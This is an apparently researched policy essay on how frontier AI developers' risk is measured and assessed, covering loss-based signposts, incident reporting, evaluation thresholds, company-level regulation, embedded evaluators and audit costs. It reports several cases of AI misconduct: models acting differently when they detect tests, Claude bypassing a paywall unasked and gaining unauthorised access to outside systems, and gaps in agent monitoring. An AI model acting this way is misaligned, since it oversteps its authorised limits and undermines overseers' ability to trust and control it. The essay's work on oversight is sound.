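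OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%. The later rate is based on less than a year of data.

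In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that public information explains most of the break. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated improvements, along with computing power it had been unable to use well, in quick succession. If so, the curve would flatten once the backlog ran out. Gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold acceleration of research.

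The same break also did not appear in broader measures, including Epoch AI's index and MCI, an index in the November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the explanation METR proposed on 5 December, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a research note that had received less review than its usual reports.

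Pretraining loss can also fail to reflect large gains in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Loss is still useful as an early signpost because a developer can measure it before that stage and use it to forecast how strong the model will be.

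Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using loss much as a signpost requires, with a response as well as a threshold. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and discussing the drawbacks of such limits. One is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

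*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Two rival companies have now published a measure that both used to keep private. Outsiders still can't repeat OpenAI's measurement, because they have neither the base models nor the code sample.

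### How signposts fail

Most of the signposts for the period before release depend on data that only the developer holds. The developer can withhold or redact this data, and METR has noted that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. The developer may also be unaware of a problem. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters and then revised its assessment of some chemical and biological risks. An evaluator can limit redaction by agreeing with the developer, before the work starts, on a few results that must stay unredacted. These could include the estimated pace and its uncertainty, since a competitor would learn little from either number.

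Measures also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further gains. The benchmarks behind AECI are increasingly saturated too. In February 2026, METR explained that its study of how much AI speeds up software developers was systematically missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so the estimated speedup was probably too low. It expected this bias to grow as AI improved. Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically reported that AI had tripled their speed but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR saw reasons to doubt the size of even these gains.

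The practical remedy is to introduce a replacement measure while the old one still works, and run both for a while. If the old measure shows growth of 20% over six months and the new one shows 22%, people can trust the new one when the old one reaches its maximum. If they wait until then to introduce the new one, they can't connect the two series.

Incident counts are hard to interpret because they depend on what people look for and what they have to report. Suppose a company has 20 incidents in one quarter and its monitors catch 30% of them, so it reports 6. It then improves the monitors to catch 60%, and the next quarter it has 15 incidents and reports 9. The reported number has risen by half although the true number has fallen by a quarter. A new law that makes near misses reportable would have a similar effect.

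A low count also offers little reassurance if the monitor has gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents up to July. Models can also lower the count by behaving well when they recognise a test. In November METR listed research, covering 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, in which recent models had become better at telling the two kinds apart.

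Companies should publish how much work their agents did and how much of it they monitored, alongside the number of incidents. They can estimate the share they catch by planting harmless simulated incidents and counting how many the monitors flag. They should also define what counts as an incident. Bot Mutiny describes an internal statistics project in which Claude got around a paywall to collect Georgia vote counts without being asked. The model reached no individual voter records, so a definition based on harm might exclude the case. A definition based on unauthorised action would include it and give better warning.

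### The threshold Anthropic may have crossed

Even a good measure fails if people argue about its threshold once they reach it. Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly explains the difference.

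In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

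METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the longer assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low. In early November, Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

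Anthropic's caution in August was statistically defensible, since nobody could measure the pace precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. But its evidence had been disputed before. In May, METR (2026) judged that the corresponding section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a survey of employees' model use was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

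A better threshold would specify in advance which index, models and baseline period the calculation uses. These choices can decide the result. The calculation gave 1.9 for Anthropic's own models and 1.4 for all developers' models, and a slow stretch before late 2025 may have made the later increase look larger than it was.

The rule should also specify what happens when the confidence interval includes the threshold. The company could take a less disruptive step right away, such as an outside review, and wait until the central estimate passes the threshold before taking a more disruptive one, such as halting internal use. METR's main estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, would have triggered the review but not the halt.

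METR's verdict on the July models came 113 days after the date it concerned. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more progress in that time than it used to make in seven months. That delay is a good reason to commission the outside review when the pace reaches 1.5 times the old one, instead of waiting for it to double.

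## Assessing the company on a schedule

A company-level assessment covers all of a developer's models and safeguards at a given date, whatever the developer is about to release. Annual accounts similarly describe a company's finances on a set date, even if it launched nothing that year. Collecting this information in advance also helps outside reviewers. If the company has assessed only the models it plans to sell, their review will start slowly because they will first have to find out which other models exist, what work they do and who monitors them.

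In late 2025 METR announced that it would periodically assess each company "as an entity" for the risk of losing control of AI, instead of concentrating on single models. METR lists nine model evaluation reports from 2025 and only two from 2026. In 2026 it also ran a pilot assessment of four companies and studied the pace of research at Anthropic.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should do something similar. They want rules that apply to large AI developers because of what the company is, rather than what any one of its models can do. They think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a manufacturer usually can't make a medicine more dangerous after it has left the factory. A bank's products can go from safe to risky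 overnight if its internal processes fail, so many financial rules apply to the bank as a whole.

They argue in part that rules about models are hard to write. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, which almost certainly used fewer but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Counting the operations is also difficult, because a law has to specify whether repeated work counts twice when engineers restart a failed training run from a checkpoint. A law could instead apply once a developer finds a dangerous ability, but that would give developers a reason not to look for one.

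They also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. Thieves might steal a valuable training method, or an insider might sabotage the company's security. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of hazardous biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each could look safe when tested alone, even though the agent could get the missing knowledge from the weaker model.

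As an example of a trigger, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Such a developer might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying. Between those dates, it would also disclose major decisions, such as adopting a new form of training that is likely to make its models much more capable. This would avoid the need to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Someone would still have to judge which decisions are major, but the next regular disclosure would limit the damage from a mistake.

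### Who a spending threshold would miss

A month before that paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against generic thresholds based on features of the developer. By conventional measures such as headcount, companies like Anthropic and OpenAI can look small, while a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI looks large. A threshold based on AI spending mostly avoids these two problems, but it could still miss a small developer that builds an influential and potentially risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in the report's other example.

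Training compute also has advantages as a trigger. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that, among models of a given type, it is strongly correlated with capability and fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The California report supports using it only as a first filter, if at all.

A company might also try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting itself up. If it divides $1.2 billion equally among three subsidiaries, each spends only $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. This seems right. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from developers behind the frontier. This is already a practical problem, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by only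 four to seven months.

The case for company-level rules is therefore strongest for harm that begins inside the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which a law would cover the whole company once the company had trained a model above a compute threshold. That would cover a developer that spends little in total but trains one very large model, though it would still miss a dangerous model that needed little compute.

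### How often to look at what

A company doesn't need to reassess everything at the same time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three levels: the models, the systems around them, and the company's governance. Findings about models go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new prompts and ways around safeguards. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and the rules about who can approve or stop a deployment change least.

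*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar mixture: periodic deep reviews of governance and safety culture, extra reviews after releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated checks of fast-changing parts. Ball and Ramakrishnan are both co-authors, so this is not entirely independent support. The paper's most useful addition is that each finding should come with the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them fails. For example, a finding that the company monitors all its internal agents would lapse on the day a team started running agents on servers the monitors don't cover, even if the next scheduled review were months away.

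### The check before wide internal use

A developer would use the first instrument before giving most of its staff access to a new model. Anthropic did this with its 24-hour check of Mythos Preview, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section on review before internal deployment. The check has to be short because an early model may change within days. Gomez and colleagues warn that full audits may not be feasible for models that developers update rapidly before release.

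A short check can inform a decision about permissions, but it can't establish that a model is safe, as the later incidents with Mythos Preview showed. The company might let the model read code but not run it for the first two weeks, then review the logs before allowing more. Real work would then provide some of the evidence that a one-day test lacks, at a stage when mistakes are easier to undo.

### The internal-use risk report

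Once the model is in use, the developer would write a fuller report. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a guide to these reports, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. A developer can use one report for the laws in California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice. The report can usually focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model.

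The guide's template has three risk factors and two threat vectors, or possible routes to harm. Harm requires all three factors and at least one vector. The report gives six sets of indicators, one for each pairing of factor and vector. METR's means, motive and opportunity fit this structure well. As an illustration, the table below uses them as the factors, with a misbehaving model and a malicious insider as the vectors.

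| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts on its own | Scores on tests of hacking and stealth | Rate of serious rule-breaking in everyday work | Share of its activity that nobody monitors |
| An insider misuses the model | Number of staff with access to versions that refuse nothing | Concerns that staff vetting has raised | Share of staff requests that the company doesn't log |

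Because harm requires all three factors, a developer can argue that a model is safe enough by showing that any one of them is absent. A model with strong hacking skills might be acceptable if it can't reach anything worth attacking. But if the argument depends on one factor, an error about that factor defeats it. Readers should therefore check whether the developer has good evidence that a second factor is also absent.

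The institute intends the indicators about insiders mainly for confidential use by regulators. This is sensible, since a public list of what the company fails to log would help a malicious employee. It also means the public can judge only part of the case.

### Anthropic's public risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports, which began with a pilot in October 2025, are the best-documented attempt to assess a company's models periodically and in public. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's deployed models would act in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the argument covered both internal and external use, as well as future models within a stated scope. A new launch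 would therefore not automatically require a new report.

One section of the February 2026 report argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low. METR's review in May criticized the section's employee survey for being small and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, which could be dangerous too.

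METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The tests are fairly good evidence, but the lack of reports is weaker because outsiders might not hear about a model automating work inside the company. Anthropic therefore probably reached the right answer in February without publishing an adequate argument for it.

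The August report is 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, it covers three kinds of threat: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights several disclosures. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It revealed an internal model, called Model 2, that it has no plans to release. It also gave details of the eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, when filters that should block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

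A launch test would probably not have revealed either Model 2 or the missing filters, because Model 2 has no launch and the filters could have worked perfectly on the public product. Anthropic argues in the report that, for most kinds of misalignment it considers, catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use than from internal use. If that is correct, a test at the public launch comes too late for most of this risk.

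Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of periodic reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. His praise assumes that the company is not leaving out the worst facts, which only an outsider can check.

### What an outside reviewer can check

METR's reviews of the August report show how much a review depends on access. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering any conclusions.

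Reviewers with only the company's report can find a gap in its argument, but they can't tell whether the company has described its own monitoring accurately. For its November review of the automated research section, METR also had extensive non-public data, so it could calculate for itself how close Anthropic was to its early-warning threshold.

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know about it when it assessed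 that model's risks in February. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for another organisation but is based inside a developer, with access comparable to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having embedded evaluators and called on its rivals to do the same. He compared the evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

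Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. It also argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to benefit from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. Its point about timing is still correct, since most of the agents in that attack ran on a prototype with no planned release.

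Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR publishes the results, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

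Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR, which accepts no payment for its assessments, meets these criteria more clearly than a firm with a large joint investment.

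### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind do instead

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but considers them short of that pledge. The evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers have, depending on what each project needs.

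- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether models have tried this, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
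- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth.

The main difference is that OpenAI and its evaluators agreed on the questions in advance. This helps a small team finish on time, but makes the evaluators less likely to find something nobody had thought to ask about, as happened with Anthropic's missing transcripts. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is useful, but employees may still hesitate to talk to someone who has to check what they say with the company.

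Google DeepMind relies more on the launch, and its framework normally requires a full assessment beforehand. Google took part in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 and signed the White House Accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator. But METR's list of published model evaluations, which goes back to 2023, includes none of Google's models. Outsiders therefore have less independent evidence about Google than about the other two companies.

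### Should evaluators verify claims or produce evidence?

In most proposals for outside review, the company makes a claim about safety and an auditor checks it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this starts in the wrong place. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

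Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists. They would form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from fast progress, could help set standards. The public could judge the evaluators, because a weak investigation would be easier to recognise.

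METR's May review supports Cotra's argument. METR set out to check a claim and found the evidence for it inadequate, so the most useful next step was to collect better evidence. METR's current proposal for assessing companies follows this approach. The assessments would cover whether training might be hiding signs of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its own development.

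Brundage and colleagues give more weight to verification. They argue that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so outsiders must rely partly on an auditor's judgement. They propose four levels of assurance to show how much an audit establishes. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest, which isn't yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

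Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, so the two positions differ mostly in their priorities. Hers currently seem right for the risk of losing control, because even an honest company often doesn't know the answer. Verification is already useful for simpler facts, such as whether a filter was switched on. Discovering that Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months didn't require a new science of alignment.

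### Who can make the company cooperate

These arrangements depend heavily on goodwill. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, finds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Even a company that publishes a lot can choose what to leave out. In September the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) released a letter complaining that Anthropic had not answered a question about how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits.

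In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no legal powers, only the authority that Anthropic gives it and can take away. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

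METR's published work only partly answers the worry about capture. It has criticised Anthropic's evidence sharply, but in both May and November it agreed that the risk was low. A captured evaluator might do that, and so might an honest one if the risk really was low. Readers can tell them apart only by examining the evidence, so redaction makes the worry worse. In November, METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

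Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report even when the public gets a redacted one. Lawmakers could also create a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, an option the US executive branch is considering, according to Lawfare. That would reduce the dependence on goodwill, but critics worry that the industry would capture this body as well.

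### Keeping a moment to say no

A schedule also lacks the approval decision that comes before a launch, when everyone involved knows the release could be refused. A periodic report mostly covers models that people are already using. If its findings are bad, somebody has to take a working tool away from colleagues who have planned around it, and it is easier to file the report and promise improvements in the next one.

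The developer can restore a decision point by making permission to use a model temporary. For example, the board could approve a model for internal use for six months, based on the assumptions in the current risk report. If the next report is late or an assumption fails, the permission ends unless a named person renews it in writing, which gives an auditor a decision to examine later.

The check before wide internal use and the test before release would each remain a separate gate. Gomez and colleagues say an internal auditor should review, among other things, release gates and the power to override them. At each scheduled review, the auditor could check who approved each model, what evidence they had at the time, and whether anyone had ever refused to approve one.

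## Putting the checks together and counting their cost

A developer that wants a check before internal use, a launch test and re-tests still has to decide when to run each one and who can act on a bad result. A hypothetical timeline illustrates these choices. The developer's staff start using a model on day 0, and the developer launches it on day 90. On day 150 the developer updates it without announcing the change. On day 240 an outsider publishes scaffolding that makes the same weights much more capable. The developer retires the model on day 360.

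### How much of the year a test covers

If the developer tests the model only for its launch, the result applies from day 90, because it describes the version and safeguards that customers get. It stops applying on day 150, when the update replaces that version. The fuller schedule in the table adds a check before internal use and a re-test within 14 days of each change.

| Period | Length in days | Days covered by one launch test | Days covered by the fuller schedule |
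|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use (days 0–90) | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Launched version (days 90–150) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| After the update (days 150–240) | 90 | 0 | 76 |
| After the new scaffolding (days 240–360) | 120 | 0 | 106 |
| Total | 360 | 60 (17%) | 332 (92%) |

The 92% figure is slightly too high because the developer knows the date of its own update but may not notice somebody else's scaffolding right away. If noticing took 20 days, the fuller schedule would cover 312 days, or 87%.

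### Why days covered are not risk covered

In this table, a day when ten engineers try the model counts as much as a day when millions of strangers use it. An assessor can correct for this by giving the more dangerous days more weight. The next table shows what share of the total risk each approach covers under four assumptions about where the danger lies.

| Assumption | One launch test | Fuller schedule |
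|---|---|---|
| Every day is equally risky | 17% | 92% |
| Each day of internal use before launch counts three times | 11% | 95% |
| Each of the 60 days after launch counts ten times | 67% | 97% |
| Each of the 14 days after the new scaffolding appears counts ten times | 12% | 68% |

A single gate does fairly well under the third assumption, which fits a model whose main danger is a rush of malicious customers at launch. Under the fourth, even the fuller schedule misses almost a third of the risk, because attackers try the new scaffolding while the testers are still working. A faster re-test would help a little. Tightening the filters and usage limits on the day the scaffolding appears, then relaxing them if the re-test goes well, would help more.

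The weights are guesses, but a developer that ignored them and ranked the four assessments only by days covered would drop the launch test first, because it covers the fewest days. The model would then reach the public untested.

The quality of each check matters too. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed the behaviour that later worried the company most. If the check before internal use is only half as informative as a full test, those 90 days should perhaps count as 45, reducing the total to 287 days, or 80%. Even a valid, alarming result protects nobody unless someone has the power to act on it.

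### A design for each stage

The table below turns the example into a set of duties, with somebody at each stage who can stop the model or withdraw it.

| Stage | Trigger | Assessor | Evidence | Decision | Power to stop or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, day 0 | Before most staff get access | The developer's safety team, with embedded evaluators if it has them | Short tests; replays of real work; results from earlier checkpoints | Which permissions to give, and until when | The head of security can cut off access |
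| Launch, day 90 | Before anyone outside gets access | Outside evaluators and the developer | Full tests with and without safeguards; a hash of the weights; saved replies | Release, restrict or hold back; set re-test limits and an expiry date | The board can refuse, as can a regulator where the law allows |
| Update, day 150 | Automated tests for every update; a full test if the results exceed the agreed limits | The developer, then outside evaluators | Change since the last fully tested version | Keep the update or undo it | The release team can return users to the tested version |
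| New scaffolding, day 240 | A jump in what the old weights can do, or the expiry date | Outside testers | Earlier tests repeated with the new tools | Tighten filters and usage limits, or leave them | The developer can suspend risky features or the whole model |
| Retirement, day 360 | The withdrawal date | The security team, with an auditor checking a sample | A list of every copy and every remaining use | Delete each copy or keep it under guard | The head of security can revoke all remaining access |

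The first two assessments have to finish by their trigger dates, so they must start earlier. A launch test that takes four weeks has to begin around day 62. The developer has to stop changing the model that day or show that later changes stayed within the limits that would apply to an update.

Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, reports that outside reviewers now want to start even earlier, with checkpoints from throughout training. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, says evaluators could compare the checkpoints to see when a worrying behaviour first appeared. They could also examine what training had rewarded.

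A developer may refuse to hand over some of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do. Without such a rule, a developer could do better by withholding a bad result than by sharing it.

A model can still pose a risk after it is retired, because another product may still send it some requests and a thief can still run a stolen copy. Retirement is easy to forget because it seems to end the risk. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) notes that the US standards agency's risk management framework calls for controlled decommissioning.

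### Monitoring after release

Between assessments, the developer has to rely on monitoring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* divides the information the developer can use into three kinds. Integration data show where other companies have built the model into their products. Usage data, such as activity logs and user feedback, show what people do with those products, and impact and incident data show what went wrong.

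In the example, integration data might show on day 245 that hundreds of customers had adopted the new scaffolding. Usage logs might show a rise in attempts to scan other people's networks, and a company might file an incident report after someone broke into its network. The developer would want to react to the adoption data without waiting for the incident report.

A developer may not see every sign of serious trouble with its model. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that use it, rather than through the developers. Those companies hold much of the usage data, so their contracts should require them to report any such signs to the developer. Developers can also put hidden patterns in a model's output so that investigators can trace harmful text back to it, but this doesn't help when the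 harm comes from an agent's actions.

### Reporting incidents, with aviation as the model

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends looking at how other fields collect reports of harm and near misses. Aviation has a useful example. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

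The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach everyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and issues alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it didn't involve an accident or a crime.

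An AI version would need a body that could receive reports but not impose fines. Employees, outside testers and companies could report near misses to it, and it would share the lessons without naming anyone. OpenAI's staff knew in June 2026 that agents in a hacking evaluation were using an improvised message board. An alert then might have prompted other testers to check what their agents could reach, a month before AISI's incident.

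The comparison is weaker in two respects. Aviation has many thousands of pilots, but so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one a report described. A waiver is also worth little to a company that faces few penalties. Reports of actual harm should therefore stay compulsory, as they are under the laws in California and New York, and the confidential channel should be only for near misses.

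Any scheme also depends on people agreeing about what to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds gaps between how existing frameworks define, monitor and report incidents, and offers a common template as a starting point. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* adds that researchers have rarely checked whether the legal duties apply when a system causes harm. A regulator could check this with little effort by going through last year's known incidents and identifying which rule, if any, would have required a report of each one.

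### What four assessments cost

The fuller schedule needs four assessments instead of one. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an outside audit at their lowest level of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000, so four would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. At the next level, an audit takes months and costs $1 million or more, but the auditors also verify that the model they examined is the one in use.

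The largest developers can afford this. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion or more in evaluation over five years, which averages at least $200 million a year. That is enough for more than 300 lower-level audits a year, even at the top of their price range.

Time and skilled people are harder to find. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed:

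| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. None of these evaluators had that long. The figures don't show a steady decline, and they leave out cases where nobody disclosed the time. But some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers also often have to share one capped connection to the model, so they can't make up for a short test period by running more tests at once.

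The 14-day re-tests in the example are themselves only half as long as the Code's standard. If each took 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, the fuller schedule would cover 304 days, or 84%. It would also take up a lot of staff time. A team that works on one 20-day assessment at a time can finish about 12 a year, which is enough for 12 models with a launch test each, or for three models on the fuller schedule. The supply of such teams is small. Irregular, one of the better-known testing companies, has roughly 45 employees, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

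The tests themselves vary widely in price. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight standard benchmarks at about $800. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) skipped one run because it would have cost about $20,000. New tests of dangerous abilities can cost far more. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking benchmark based on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of ten could cost more than a whole audit. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that rising costs are putting benchmarking out of reach for academic and independent groups, which would leave fewer people able to check a developer's results.

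### Lighter checks and automation

A developer doesn't need to run every check on every change, but the cost of even automated tests of small updates adds up. *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that teams repeat their tests after each change to a prompt, scaffold or model, and that one pass through one benchmark can cost more than $2,200. It tries to reduce this cost by predicting the outcome of an agent's run before it finishes.

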